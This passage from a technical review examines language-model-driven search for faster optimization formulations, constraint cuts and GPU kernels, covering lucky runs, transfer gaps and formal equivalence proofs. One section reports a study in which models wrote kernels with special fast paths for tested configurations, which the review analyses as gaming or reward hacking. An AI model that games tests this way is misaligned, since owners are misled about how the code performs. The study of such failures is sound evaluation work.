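| Job-shop scheduling | 17.7 | 15.4 | 1.1 |
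| Bin packing | 1.44 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| Facility location | 59.4 | 44.3 | 1.3 |
| Quadratic assignment | 37.8 | 34.5 | 1.1 |
| Neural network verification | 67.6 | 21.4 | 3.2 |
| Olympiad tiling puzzle | 99.4 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

The paper's headline speedup of 5.5 comes from the last row, a puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to cover a square grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving one open square in every row and column. The test used only four grids, from 7 × 7 to 10 × 10. The competing formulation failed to finish one of them, so the real speedup may be higher, but four grids are little evidence. On the five problems that experts have studied for decades, the speedup was between 1.1 and 2.1.

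Some of the evolved formulations also do some computation before the solver starts. The one for job-shop scheduling builds a schedule with simple rules and uses that schedule's length to limit the start time of every operation. This is ordinary good modelling, but the harness has to include the time it takes in t.

Much of the gain was specific to Gurobi, though an owner who uses only Gurobi still saves the time. The travelling-salesman formulation evolved on Gurobi lost its advantage on COPT and did worse still on SCIP. It solved 9 of the 100 largest instances on SCIP, compared with 11 for the old MTZ formulation and 38 for a formulation that FormuEvo evolved on SCIP. More of the gain carried over for job-shop scheduling. The Gurobi formulation solved 47 instances on SCIP, compared with 39 for the best expert formulation and 94 for the one evolved on SCIP.

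### Reformulating constraint programs

Michailidis and colleagues tested their loop on eight standard problems, with ten strategies for choosing what to show the language model and three repetitions of each, for a total of 240 runs of 100 attempts each. Each problem had 8 training instances, 8 validation instances and 16 test instances held out from the search. In 144 runs, the final formulation was faster than the baseline on the test instances. Another 67 runs returned the baseline, and in the other 29 the chosen formulation was faster on the validation instances but not on the test instances.

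Success depended heavily on the problem. Nearly every run improved on the baseline for assigning aircraft to flights, loading containers onto ships and sequencing cars on an assembly line, with average speedups between 3.1 and 4.3. Only 2 of 30 runs improved on it for block designs.

None of the chosen formulations gave an invalid answer on the test instances, though six ran out of time on at least one. Checking answers against the baseline's constraints is a strong test for these problems because they have no objective to optimise, so any answer that satisfies the constraints is correct. Only 31.5% to 45.5% of attempts, depending on the strategy, passed on all the training instances, though many of the others were just too slow.

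Michailidis and colleagues examined every formulation that beat the baseline and found that most used techniques established in the literature. All 29 faster car-sequencing formulations used a grid of yes-or-no variables to represent which class of car goes in which position. Half of the 24 faster formulations for error-correcting codes replaced a repeated distance calculation with a table of precomputed values. An expert might have made the same changes, which is good evidence that the gains were legitimate. The largest gain, a 250-fold speedup on covering arrays, is less clearly legitimate because that formulation restricts which solutions the solver can return.

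It is uncertain how much the language model learned about CP-SAT in particular. One strategy showed it only the baseline and the baseline's running times, hiding its earlier attempts, and reached an average speedup of 1.99, the third best of the ten. The best strategy reached 2.26 by keeping attempts that were fast on different instances. It compared running times instance by instance, so it used a performance profile in the sense meant here. But its lead came from the covering arrays problem. Without that problem, its average falls to 1.93, while the average for the strategy that hid earlier attempts rises to about 2.2.

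Much of the gain therefore seems to come from general knowledge of modelling, with CP-SAT used to select the ideas that worked. FormuEvo benefited more from feedback, perhaps because it included the solver's internal statistics. Michailidis and colleagues supplied only validity and running times, and suggest adding counts of propagations and conflicts in future work.

Selecting on validation instances improved the average test speedup of all ten strategies. Many similar systems instead return the candidate that scored best in training, which Michailidis and colleagues also evaluated in every run to compare the two rules. The difference was clear on covering arrays, where the training instances were small. Formulations that were fast on those often timed out on the larger validation instances, and the loop fell back on the baseline. Still, 29 of the 173 new formulations that passed validation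 were no faster in the test.

### Rewarding nodes and iterations instead of time

FormuEvo uses the solver's statistics as advice and the running time as the score. Zhao and colleagues put the statistics into the score itself. The measure of effort in their efficiency reward differs between linear and mixed-integer programs:

```
linear programs          reward  =  1 − tanh(iterations / 15)
mixed-integer programs   M       =  0.5 × scaled gap  +  0.5 × scaled nodes
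```

An iteration is one step of the algorithm that solves a linear program. For a mixed-integer program, M goes into the same kind of tanh formula. Such counts are attractive partly because, unlike running times, they should not change when the computer is busy.

Nodes and iterations do not all take the same time, which is the obvious weakness of counting them. A formulation might need 1,000 nodes at 0.01 seconds each, or 10 seconds in all. A larger version that needs 100 nodes at 0.2 seconds each has a tenth as many nodes but takes 20 seconds. In the earlier formula, the apparent gain is a measurement error, because the harness records a time saving that did not occur. The travelling-salesman formulation with the tightest relaxation carries this risk. On 30 cities, it would probably need few nodes, but it took about ten times as long as the flow formulation.

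Zhao and colleagues' case study contains a milder example. Their model and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a correct formulation of an aircraft assignment problem, but DeepSeek-V3's had 384 extra constraints requiring every variable to be non-negative, which Gurobi assumes anyway. Both formulations needed 29 iterations, but one took 0.0063 seconds and the other 0.0186. Presolve probably deleted the extra constraints, which would explain the equal iteration counts. The 12-millisecond difference may be partly noise, but a score based on iterations would not reflect it even if it were real.

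The gap is an odd measure to combine with correctness, because a solver that finishes has closed the gap. If the harness reads it at the end of a completed run, it will be close to zero for nearly every formulation. FormuEvo uses the gap at the first relaxation, which is more informative about the formulation, but the facility location results show that it is still only a clue to running time.

The tanh formula also flattens quickly. A linear program that takes 29 iterations earns a reward of about 0.04, and reducing the count from 200 to 100 would change the reward by less than 0.00001. The formula is therefore most sensitive on small problems, where speed matters least.

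This doesn't show that Zhao and colleagues' model learned to exploit the counts, and its formulations also solved faster. But when a statistic is the reward, training reinforces whatever improved it, even if the statistic is misleading. In FormuEvo, a misleading statistic leads to a poor suggestion, but timing the solver then shows that it is poor. An owner can apply the substitution test by timing the same formulations and checking whether the ones with better counts are also faster.

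### Searching for a solver's weaknesses

A generator can also look for inputs on which a solver does badly. Bossek and Wagner (2021), in *Generating Instances with Performance Differences for More Than Just Two Algorithms*, describe research that uses evolutionary search to create instances that are hard for one solver and easy for another. The simplest procedure starts with a random instance, changes it at random, runs the solvers, and keeps the new instance if it scores at least as well as the old one. To favour solver A over solver B, the score can be the difference or ratio between their results.

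With three or more solvers, there is no single direction in which to push. Bossek and Wagner propose several scores, one of which rewards instances that spread the solvers' results apart. For three solvers with results in increasing order, it is:

```
score  =  (middle − worst) × (best − middle)
```

Results of 0, 50 and 100 score 2,500, while 0, 10 and 100 score 900, so the search favours instances that separate all three solvers. Another method first gets the solvers into a desired order and then widens the differences between them.

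They tried these methods on the travelling thief problem, in which a thief visits every city once and picks up items that slow the rest of the journey. One of their three solvers improves only the choice of items after an initial phase, one improves only the route, and the third improves both. The third is generally the best, and nobody knew in advance what kind of instance would put it at a disadvantage, so they used the search to find out. The methods were promising, but they depend on the solvers having different strengths, because no search can make a solver come last if it beats the others by a wide margin on every instance.

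Exploiting a weakness is the purpose of this work. A researcher who evolves an instance is free to change it, because it is useful only for learning about the solvers, whereas a planner who needs a flight schedule cannot swap it for one that is easier to solve. Bossek and Wagner give two uses for the results: understanding what each solver is good at, and building collections of instances from which a program can learn to choose the right solver for a new problem. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues likewise include finding strengths and weaknesses among the ordinary goals of benchmarking.

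Evolved instances can also correct a bias in existing tests. Almost all the studies of the travelling thief problem that Bossek and Wagner knew of used the same 9,720 instances, published in 2014. Good solutions to those instances tend to have nearly optimal routes, and many solvers construct a route first and consider the items later. Bossek and Wagner think this has limited the development of other approaches. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues see a related risk in competitions, which may encourage algorithms that fit the test problems too closely.

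The distinction between intended gains and reward hacking still applies when the aim is to make a solver look bad. Suppose each instance is scored by B's running time minus A's. A high score is an intended gain if B really is slow on the instance, but it is reward hacking if A quickly returns a wrong answer that passes the check, or if the clock keeps running after B has finished. The wrong answer would be useful to a researcher looking for bugs, but it is not evidence that A is fast.

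Instance space analysis tries to identify what makes instances hard, which is not clear from individual hard instances. It describes each instance by measurable features and maps the regions where a solver does well. According to the summary in *Algorithm Instance Footprint* (Nikolikj, Doerr and colleagues, 2023), the method compresses the features so that researchers can plot the instances, then trains a classifier to mark the areas where the evidence of good performance is strongest. The size, density and purity of those areas indicate how broad and reliable the solver's strengths are.

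Their own method works on one solver at a time. They trained a model to predict, from 30 features of a problem instance, how close the solver would get to the optimum within a fixed number of evaluations. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. They counted an instance as easy if the solver did at least as well as its median result on the training instances, a threshold they chose for illustration. The solver was a version of differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions. The test set contained 24 mathematical functions in five variants each.

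The solver did well on every variant of three functions and badly on every variant of six, and the model predicted all of these results to within 15%. The features offer some explanation of why these nine functions are easy or hard for this solver. The solver also did well on five other functions, but the model's predictions were too far off to explain why.

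## Lucky runs and speed that does not last

A formulation can give correct answers and show an accurately measured speedup that disappears the next time someone uses it. Replacing the checker or the clock would not reveal the problem, because both work correctly. Such speedups are common with mixed-integer solvers, because changes that leave a problem mathematically equivalent can greatly alter its solving time.

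### How a tie changes the search

Performance variability is variation in running time caused by neutral changes, such as a new random seed or a different order of constraints. Much of it starts with ties. Suppose the objective is to maximise x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where each variable is 0 or 1 and a constraint limits the sum to 1.5. The relaxation can reach 1.5 with the values (1, ½, 0) or (0, 1, ½). Both solutions give the same bound, but the solver has to branch on x₂ if it gets the first and on x₃ if it gets the second. In a larger problem, where other constraints connect these variables to hundreds more, the two choices can lead to search trees of very different sizes.

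Gurobi uses random numbers to break ties throughout the search, such as when it takes a step in its linear-programming algorithm or chooses a branching variable. The order of the constraints can also decide a tie. According to the *Parameter Tuning Tool* page of Gurobi's manual, breaking a single tie differently can lead to an entirely different search, and subtle changes have changed performance by a factor of 100.

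In *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026) isolated this effect by building a 13-variable problem whose relaxation has many solutions with the same value. Over 1,000 seeds, SCIP needed between 6 and 20 nodes. Starting the search from a relaxation solution with fewer fractional variables reduced the range to between 6 and 8, and no seed needed more nodes than before.

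### A hundred runs of one problem

In *When Solvers Get Moody*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) ran SCIP 100 times on one problem from MIPLIB 2017, a standard library of mixed-integer programs. They changed only the random seed between runs, though the seed also shuffled the constraints and variables. Most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 reached the four-hour limit. The smallest search tree had 2,837 nodes and the largest about 3.8 million.

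They did the same for 1,009 problems from the library, and ran 388 of these on Gurobi as well. They then gave each problem a variability score:

```
score  =  0.65 × time  +  0.20 × iterations  +  0.10 × nodes  +  0.05 × gap
```

Each term is the spread of that quantity over the 100 runs divided by its average, calculated so that outlying runs count for less. Many problems were nearly stable, while a minority varied widely, and neither problem size nor average solving time explained the difference. The rank correlation between the two solvers' scores was 0.40, so a problem that is erratic on one solver is only somewhat more likely to be erratic on the other. This figure may be too high, because the weights were chosen to minimise disagreement between the solvers.

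A model trained on features of each problem and its first relaxation could predict part of this variability. On held-out problems, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the actual scores. The strongest predictor of high variability was a relaxation with many equally good solutions, and repeated coefficients also tended to go with higher variability. The test excluded problems on which the two solvers' scores differed by more than 0.15, which may have made prediction easier. A harness could use the model to decide which problems to time repeatedly, but a generator could not use it to find a lucky run, because it doesn't predict which seed will be fast.

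### The best of ten

Suppose a generator writes ten orderings of the same constraints. Each takes 100 seconds on average, and the luck of the search adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The harness times each ordering once and keeps the fastest. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations below the mean on average, so:

```
expected best time  =  100 − 1.54 × 20  ≈  69 seconds
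```

The harness reports a speedup of about 1.4, but the winner averages 100 seconds when rerun with new seeds, the same as the others. Every timing was accurate. The error comes from choosing a winner by its timing and then using the same timing to estimate its speed.

Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of the ten orderings truly averages 90 seconds, it wins only about 20% of the time. Averaging 25 seeds per ordering reduces the noise to 4 seconds. The better ordering then wins about 80% of the time, and the expected best of ten equivalent orderings rises from 69 seconds to 94. Timing only the winner again with new seeds also corrects the false speedup and takes less computation, but it does not help the harness find the better ordering.

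Real running times can be much less regular than this. On the problem with 11 timeouts, a baseline timed only once has an 11% chance of reaching the limit. If it does, most neutral changes would appear to make the solver at least 240 times as fast.

Gurobi includes a tool that searches for faster solver settings. According to the *TuneTrials* page of its manual, some of the settings the tool returns may beat the baseline only through randomness, so the tool tries each set of settings with several seeds. In the manual's example, the starting settings took 0.97, 0.80 and 1.39 seconds, an average of 1.05. After trying 36 sets, the tool reported a best average of 0.76. But if all 36 were equally fast on average and varied as much as the first, one would expect the lowest measured average to be about 0.7 seconds by chance alone. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, so the improvement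 may be real, but these figures do not establish it.

The difference between choosing after the fact and choosing in advance also appears with relaxation solutions. Adegbindin and colleagues generated up to 20 alternative starting points for each run on 20 problems. Picking the best one after seeing all the results reduced the largest tree for one problem from 11.8 million nodes to 16,905. They then fixed a rule for picking one in advance and tried it on 130 other problems. It solved 58.9% of runs within two hours, compared with 58.4% for ordinary SCIP, and the average time rose from 893 to 900 seconds. Running the rule's top five choices in parallel solved 59.9% and lowered the average time to 823 seconds, but it used six processors instead of one.

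### When a lucky run is worth having

Some owners need only one lucky run. When Adegbindin and colleagues began their 100-run experiments, one of the MIPLIB problems was still open, meaning that nobody had proved which solution was optimal. Two of the 100 runs produced a proof, one of them in 123 seconds. Such a proof is as valid as one from a method that works every time, so it was a real gain for an owner who wanted the answer.

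A lucky ordering can stay fast if nothing changes. Gurobi gives an example in which a small problem takes 1.322 units of work with seed 0, 1.410 with seed 1, and 1.322 again when the seed returns to 0. An ordering that finished in 69 seconds would therefore take about 69 seconds again on the same data, with the same seed, solver version and computer. Few owners can use this repeatability, because they already have the answer to that exact problem. An airline's schedule changes from day to day, and each change to the data can lead the solver to break ties differently.

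Running several seeds at once is a more general way to benefit from luck. If the owner runs all ten orderings every time and stops when the first one finishes, the average wait really is 69 seconds. The cost is about 690 seconds of processor time instead of 100. Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026), in *To Race or Not to Race?*, work out when such a race pays for itself. For two seeds:

```
G             =  average difference between two runs / (2 × average time)
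average wait  =  average time × (1 − G)
```

Both processors run until the first one finishes, so racing saves processor time as well as waiting time when G is above one half. In the example with normal noise, G is only 0.11, so the wait falls to 89 seconds but the processor time rises to 177. For a problem that takes 30 seconds on 89% of runs and reaches a four-hour limit on the other 11%, G is 0.87. The average wait falls from 1,611 seconds to 204, and the two processors together use 408 seconds.

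In practice, few problems benefit from racing several seeds. Based on records of more than 100,000 earlier SCIP runs, racing four seeds would raise the share of problems solved within four hours from 43.0% to 45.7%, and the average processor time from 2.4 hours to 9.4. Because of this, a more selective rule was tested, which starts three extra seeds only if at least a quarter of the eligible variables in the first relaxation show signs of a tie. On 130 problems with a two-hour limit, this rule solved 77, while a single seed and always racing four each solved 73. The rule also used 43% less processor time than always racing.

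The four extra proofs could be luck (p = 0.125). In two of the four cases where the rule beat the single seed, it had not started any extra seeds and was running the same seed as its competitor, so the difference must have come from conditions on the computer.

### Orderings that carry over to new problems

Changing the order of the items in a problem can change the formulation itself. *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (Akçay, Delorme and Sotirov, 2026) studies a version of bin packing in which some pairs of items incur a larger penalty when packed together. To remove symmetry, it allows item 1 only in bin 1, item 2 only in bins 1 and 2, and so on. If the first two items are too heavy to share a bin, item 2 must go in bin 2, which leaves the solver less to decide. If they are light enough to share, item 2 can still go in either bin. The paper found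 that the order of the items affects the size of the formulation, the strength of its relaxation and the solving time. An order that tightens the relaxation helps for a reason that does not depend on how the solver breaks ties.

In *CLCR*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to learn good constraint orders for whole families of problems. Their program sorts each problem's constraints into ten groups, and a neural network orders the groups. They trained the network on orders that had made SCIP faster or slower, using 80% of the problems in each of nine collections, and tested it on the other 20%. The average time fell from 21.1 seconds to 11.5 on set covering problems and from 63.0 to 29.4 on a network design problem.

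Success on new problems is evidence that the network learned something about how SCIP behaves on each family, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Random shuffling also beat the original order in seven of the nine collections, taking 15.6 seconds on set covering, for example. Zeng and colleagues also ran their method five times per problem and kept the best result. If run times have 20% noise, choosing the best of five lowers the expected time by about 23% even if the network has learned nothing. The network's advantage over random shuffling was 26% on set covering, but it was larger in most of the other collections and reached 68% on a diet-planning problem. A fairer test would give random shuffling five tries as well, or count the time of all five runs.

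### Kernels that fail on new configurations

GPU kernels allow a sharper test of whether speed lasts, because a researcher can run the final kernel on sizes and parameters that the search never used. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) did this for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) rewrote kernels for Apple's graphics processors over 10 to 15 rounds. A new kernel replaced the current one only if it scored higher on a few known configurations, usually three. After the search, the harness ran the final kernel once on a held-out configuration. Nobody told the models to cheat, and the task descriptions required code that worked for any permitted configuration.

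The search produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the known configurations. On the held-out one, 16 of them (30%) gave a wrong answer or failed to show a 5% gain. Gallego sorted these failures by cause:

| Grade | Failures | Cause | Example: speedup on known and held-out configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Code tuned to the known configurations, correct but neglected elsewhere | 8.14 and 0.90 |
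| B | 2 | Wrong answers from code that the search never ran | 36.5 and wrong |
| D | 3 | A method suited to the statistics of the test data | 6.87 and 1.02 |
| Benign | 2 | No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 1.26 and 1.00 |

The grade A example is a cryptographic procedure with a parameter d, which was 2 in all the known configurations. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for d = 2, described it as "the benchmark case", and left a slow general path for other values of d. The held-out configuration had d = 3. The grade D kernel sorted numbers into buckets with a method that worked well when the numbers were spread evenly, but its advantage almost disappeared when many of them fell into the same few buckets. In the benign example, the starting kernel was already running at 97% of the hardware's limit on the held-out size, so no kernel could have been much faster.

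The table omits grade C because those kernels passed. Three task descriptions had revealed the held-out configuration by mistake, and four winning kernels contained a special path for it. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, these special paths disappeared. For one kernel by GPT-5.5, the held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68. The 30% figure therefore leaves out some kernels written to fit the test and includes two harmless failures.

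A language model assigned the grades using a fixed list of definitions, and had to cite specific code or measurements for each grade. The kernel author's written reasons could support a grade but were neither required nor enough on their own. A second language model graded 21 cases without seeing the first model's results and agreed on 15. The study covers only one type of chip, with one search for each combination of task and model. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one of the original gains did not recur at all.

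Gallego also calculated how many test configurations a search of this kind would need. If the configurations are a random sample, then with probability 1 − β the score on the sample exceeds the true average by at most:

```
r  =  range of the score × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )
```

Here N is the number of configurations and k is the number of bits of feedback the search receives. Each extra bit can double the number of programs the search might reach, and with more programs, it is more likely that one will look good by chance. Even if ten rounds return only "better" or "not better", the search needs about 530 configurations to keep the error within a tenth of the range at 95% confidence. These searches used about three configurations and received much more detailed feedback.

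### Overfitting and gaming

The formula for the reported score needs another term to cover these cases, because it describes a single run of a single problem. Let the owner's runs be all those the owner will actually make, with their own data, seeds and solver version. Then:

```
average reported score on the tests  −  average true score on the owner's runs
   =  average measurement and correctness errors on the tests
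   +  (average true score on the tests  −  average true score on the owner's runs)
```

The last line is the transfer gap. For the winner of the ten orderings, the first two errors are zero and the transfer gap is 31 points, because the ordering saved 31 seconds in the test but will save nothing on average afterwards. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017), a paper on tuning solver settings, makes a similar separation. It discusses wrong results and faulty running times (some of them negative) under one heading and over-tuning under another. It recommends testing on instances that the search has not used and training on instances that represent future ones.

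A transfer gap can come from overfitting or from gaming. In overfitting, the search selects something that happens to suit the tests, as with the lucky ordering and the bucket-sorting kernel. In gaming, the output treats the test cases differently from other cases that the owner also needs, as with the kernel that has a fast path for d = 2. More seeds and more varied data reduce overfitting, but a kernel with a special path for each test case will pass any number of repeated runs. Exposing such a kernel requires testing a configuration that the generator could not guess. Gallego's held-out sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed two of them because the models had written special paths for powers of two.

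Whether special treatment counts as gaming depends on what the owner needs. Zhang and colleagues accepted kernels tuned to the dimensions of the test data, while Gallego counted similar tuning as gaming because the task required general code. For an owner who only uses d = 2, the kernel gives the full eightfold speedup and is a legitimate use of the hardware's performance profile. An owner who also uses d = 3 might still prefer this kernel to the original. If each case originally took 100 seconds, the kernel saves 88 seconds when d = 2 and adds 11 when d = 3, so it saves time overall unless d = 3 makes up more than about 89% of the work.

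*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses a different criterion. A language model reviews each kernel and classes a small bug as a minor issue, not gaming, if it probably had no material effect on speed. One of Gallego's grade B kernels had a slightly wrong constant in code that the search never ran, so the bug cannot have contributed to the measured speedup. Under this rule it would be a minor issue, but an owner who runs the kernel on the untested case would get wrong answers. The rule helps in judging whether a speedup was earned, but not whether the kernel is safe to use.

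The owner's description should also include the solver version, because an update can break ties differently and erase a lucky ordering's advantage. A tighter relaxation is more likely to stay useful, although FormuEvo's results on other solvers show that even well-tested gains can be specific to one solver. An owner who plans to keep the same version for years can reasonably accept more dependence on it than one who updates every few months.

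Some cases are hard to classify even when the owner's needs are clear. One of Opus 4.7's kernels doubled its speed in the tested mode by using a faster routine that needs more memory. In the held-out mode, each thread runs that routine 15 times instead of 3, so the kernel ran out of fast memory and fell to a third of its original speed. The code has no special path for the tested mode, and the held-out mode does not appear in the model's reasoning. Gallego classed this as gaming, while the second grader called it overfitting, which seems the better description. The two graders disagreed in the same way about one other kernel. Reclassifying both kernels as overfitting would leave nine of the 16 failures in grades A and B instead of 11.

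## Wrong answers from a changed problem

A lucky ordering of the constraints leaves the problem unchanged, but a generator can also change the problem, and the solver will then correctly solve the wrong one. Suppose a language model formulates the golf course's problem but omits the requirement that the number of pull carts be whole. With 80 guests, the solver still returns 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts, because the best solution happens to be whole. With 79 guests, it returns 17 golf carts and 11⅓ pull carts. The solver made no error either time, and a harness that tests only the 80-guest problem will not reveal the omission.

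Checking the answer against the original constraints would expose both this mistake and the presolve bug that deleted a constraint. This check cannot show that a constraint added for speed has removed a better solution.

### Four kinds of added constraint

A valid inequality removes no permitted solution. The DFJ constraints are valid for the travelling salesman problem, because every tour satisfies them.

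An optimality-preserving inequality may remove permitted solutions, but it provably leaves the optimal value unchanged. For example, in a travelling salesman problem where distances are equal in both directions, every tour is as long as its reverse, so a formulation can require the route to reach city 2 before city 3. This removes half the tours but keeps at least one of the shortest.

*LLM-Guided Evolution of Symbolic Acceleration Inequality Families for MILP* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "acceleration inequality" for an inequality that people add to save time, whether or not they can prove anything about it. The system in the paper keeps such an inequality because it passed tests on sample instances. An example would be a rule that the route may go from each city only to one of its ten nearest neighbours. Short tours consist mostly of short steps, so the rule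 would probably pass a few tests, but it could exclude the shortest tour on the next instance.

A streamliner confines the search to a small region that looks promising, at the risk that the region contains no solution. For example, someone who needs any tour under 300 km might require the route to finish each district before entering the next. Any tour under 300 km found this way solves the original problem. If the solver finds none, there may still be one that crosses between districts more often. *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models* (Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider, 2024) makes the same point about streamliners in general.

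| Added constraint | What it may remove | Basis for using it | If the solver finds no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | No permitted solution | Proof | None exists |
| Optimality-preserving | Some solutions, but never all the best ones | Proof | None exists |
| Acceleration inequality | Unknown | Tests on samples | Probably none exists |
| Streamliner | Possibly every solution | A promising guess, often tested | Nothing follows |

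These categories overlap because "acceleration inequality" describes what people know about a constraint, not what it does. An acceleration inequality that passes its tests may later turn out to be valid. Voboril and colleagues use "streamliner" just as loosely, because it is hard to tell which kind of constraint a language model has written.

### How EvoCut tests and scores its inequalities

EvoCut, which Yazdani and colleagues introduced in August 2025 and have since revised and renamed SAGE, uses language models to write acceleration inequalities for a whole class of problems. Before the search, it solves two instances almost exactly and stores each solution, along with the best solution of each linear relaxation. A new set of inequalities then has to pass three checks:

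- The code must run.
- The stored solutions must satisfy the new inequalities. If these introduce extra variables, the solver fixes the original ones and looks for suitable values for the rest.
- The inequalities must rule out at least one of the stored relaxation solutions, since otherwise they may do nothing.

Sets that pass go on to ten other instances, none of which Gurobi can finish within a fixed limit on its work. The score depends on how much of the optimality gap remains when Gurobi reaches that limit:

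```
d      =  (gap with the inequalities − gap without) / gap without
score  =  10 × e^(−average d)
```

A set of inequalities that changes nothing scores 10, and one that halves every gap scores 16.5. Over 20 generations, the language models modify and combine the higher-scoring sets.

This score can favour an inequality because the inequality is wrong. Suppose the cheapest delivery plan costs 100, the solver has found one that costs 110, and its bound is 90. An inequality that wrongly removes every plan cheaper than 108 might raise the bound to 105. The gap shrinks from 20 to 5 and the score rises to 21.2, but the new bound holds only for the changed problem, since the original still has a plan that costs 100. Only the two stored solutions protect against this.

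The checks against stored solutions do catch many errors. Depending on the language model and the prompt, between 9% and 18% of attempts failed because they excluded a stored solution. One prompt instructs the model to merge two sets of inequalities while keeping the stored solutions. The check tests exactly this requirement, which is weaker than keeping every optimal solution.

### EvoCut's gains and the evidence that they are real

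Yazdani and colleagues tested one set of inequalities for each of seven problems. They ran every test instance for up to 2,000 seconds with and without the inequalities, and recorded the gap at seven points in time. They also ran the original formulation for 48 hours to obtain as many proven optimal solutions as possible, and checked whether the inequalities excluded any of them.

| Problem | Average gap reduction on Gurobi | On HiGHS | Instances with a proven optimum |
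|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 25% | 14% | 54 of 54 |
| Network design | 15% | 5% | 77 of 81 |
| Warehouse location | 53% | 38% | 36 of 36 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 62% | 21% | 58 of 80 |
| Pickup and delivery | 57% | 5% | 0 of 165 |
| Olympiad tiling puzzle | 22% | 12% | 9 of 34 |
| Power plant scheduling | 22% | 10% | 53 of 56 |

The inequalities excluded none of the 287 proven optima, which is much stronger evidence than two stored solutions. For power plant scheduling, Yazdani and colleagues later proved that the chosen inequalities are valid. The gains carried over to HiGHS, an open solver not used in the search, but they were smaller on every problem by this measure. As with FormuEvo's formulations, much of the benefit was specific to Gurobi.

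The evidence is weakest for pickup and delivery, where the paper reports its largest speedup, 5.5 times. No proven optimum was available, so Yazdani and colleagues could only check that the bounds from the two formulations did not contradict each other. In the delivery example, the false bound of 105 would pass this check if the best plan known after 48 hours cost 106. The speedup also rests on few instances. The average covers only those where the new formulation reached the target gap, which were five of 165 for each of the four stricter targets and 20 for the loosest. The original formulation reached none of the five targets on any instance, so each of its runs counted as 4,000 seconds.

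An owner who insists on proof could instead use inequalities from the literature. In the same tests, published valid inequalities made solving warehouse location problems 3.0 times as fast, while EvoCut's made it 4.0 times as fast. The corresponding speedups were 1.9 and 3.3 for job-shop scheduling, 2.6 and 2.9 for the travelling salesman problem, and 1.0 for both on network design. Yazdani and colleagues state that they assume no general proof, and they advise users to validate the inequalities on their own problems and keep the original formulation as a fallback.

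### Proving that two formulations match

Many harnesses test a new formulation by solving a sample instance and comparing the optimal value with that of the original. Robbins and colleagues tested this method on 54 pairs of formulations, 12 of which did not match. It was right about 83% of the pairs, but it accepted seven of the 12 mismatched pairs. In two of those seven, the new formulation represented each whole number by its decimal digits, with just enough digits for the sample data. For example, two digits are enough to represent 60 carts but not 100.

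Their system, FLARE, instead tries to prove that a new formulation B works for every possible instance of an original formulation A. The definition of a match has four parts:

```
parameter map   data for A             →  data for B
forward map     each solution of A     →  a solution of B
backward map    each solution of B     →  a solution of A
objective map   objective value in A   →  objective value in B
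```

The objective map must be strictly increasing, and both solution maps must agree with it. The backward map must also be fast to compute, so that nobody can use it to do the real work of solving the problem.

MTZ satisfies this definition as a reformulation of DFJ. The data and the tour lengths stay the same. The forward map keeps a tour's x variables and sets the u variables by numbering the cities in the order they are visited. The backward map discards the u variables. The shortest MTZ tour must give a shortest DFJ tour, because the forward map would turn any shorter DFJ tour into a shorter MTZ tour.

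The definition also accepts the rule that city 2 must come before city 3, because the forward map can replace each removed tour with its reverse. However, it can reject a constraint that removes only bad solutions, even though such a constraint preserves the optimum. The forward map must send each removed solution to a remaining one with the same objective value, and there may be none.

FLARE gives both formulations and the parameter map to a coding agent, which translates them into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The agent then tries to construct the other maps and prove that they work. A final check confirms that the proof skips no steps and adds no assumptions. With Claude Opus 5 as the agent's language model, FLARE classified all 54 pairs correctly, at an average of seven minutes and $1.18 per pair. The same model was also right every time when asked for a verdict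 with the definition in the prompt, which cost about five cents but produced no proof.

A proof covers every instance, including untested ones, but failing to find a proof is inconclusive. When Robbins and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, accuracy fell to 80%, largely because it could not prove some true matches. The proof also depends on a correct translation into Lean. Robbins and colleagues had a language model audit every translation and people review a selection, and they found no errors.

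### A tour of three cities

Robbins and colleagues applied FLARE to 43 inequalities that EvoCut had proposed and found five that were not valid, all from the first two versions of the paper. One of them, for the travelling salesman problem, applies to every pair of cities i and j other than city 1:

```
x₁ᵢ + xᵢ₁ + x₁ⱼ + xⱼ₁ + xᵢⱼ + xⱼᵢ  ≤  2
```

It is meant to forbid a closed loop through city 1 and two others, as a DFJ constraint would. This is correct when there are four or more cities, because a tour that must also visit a fourth city can take at most two steps among these three.

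With exactly three cities, the loop is a complete tour. Going from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 makes x₁₂, x₂₃ and x₃₁ equal to 1. For i = 2 and j = 3, the left side is 3, which violates the limit of 2. The only other tour, in the opposite direction, also violates the limit, so the solver would report that no round trip exists.

Another of the five forbids travelling from city i to city j and back, which fails only when there are two cities. The third invalid travelling-salesman inequality also fails when there are three. Robbins and colleagues concede that such cases have no practical importance. Stating a condition on the number of cities would correct the inequalities without changing their effect on a 100-city problem.

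The two invalid inequalities for the Olympiad tiling puzzle are more serious. One requires the square immediately to the left of each open square outside the first column to be the bottom-right corner of a tile. In a 3 × 3 grid with open squares along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, one tile can cover the lower two squares of the left column, another can cover the upper two squares of the right column, and single-square tiles can cover the squares above and below the centre. This arrangement uses four tiles, the fewest possible, but the inequality forbids it because the tile to the left of the central open square ends one row too low.

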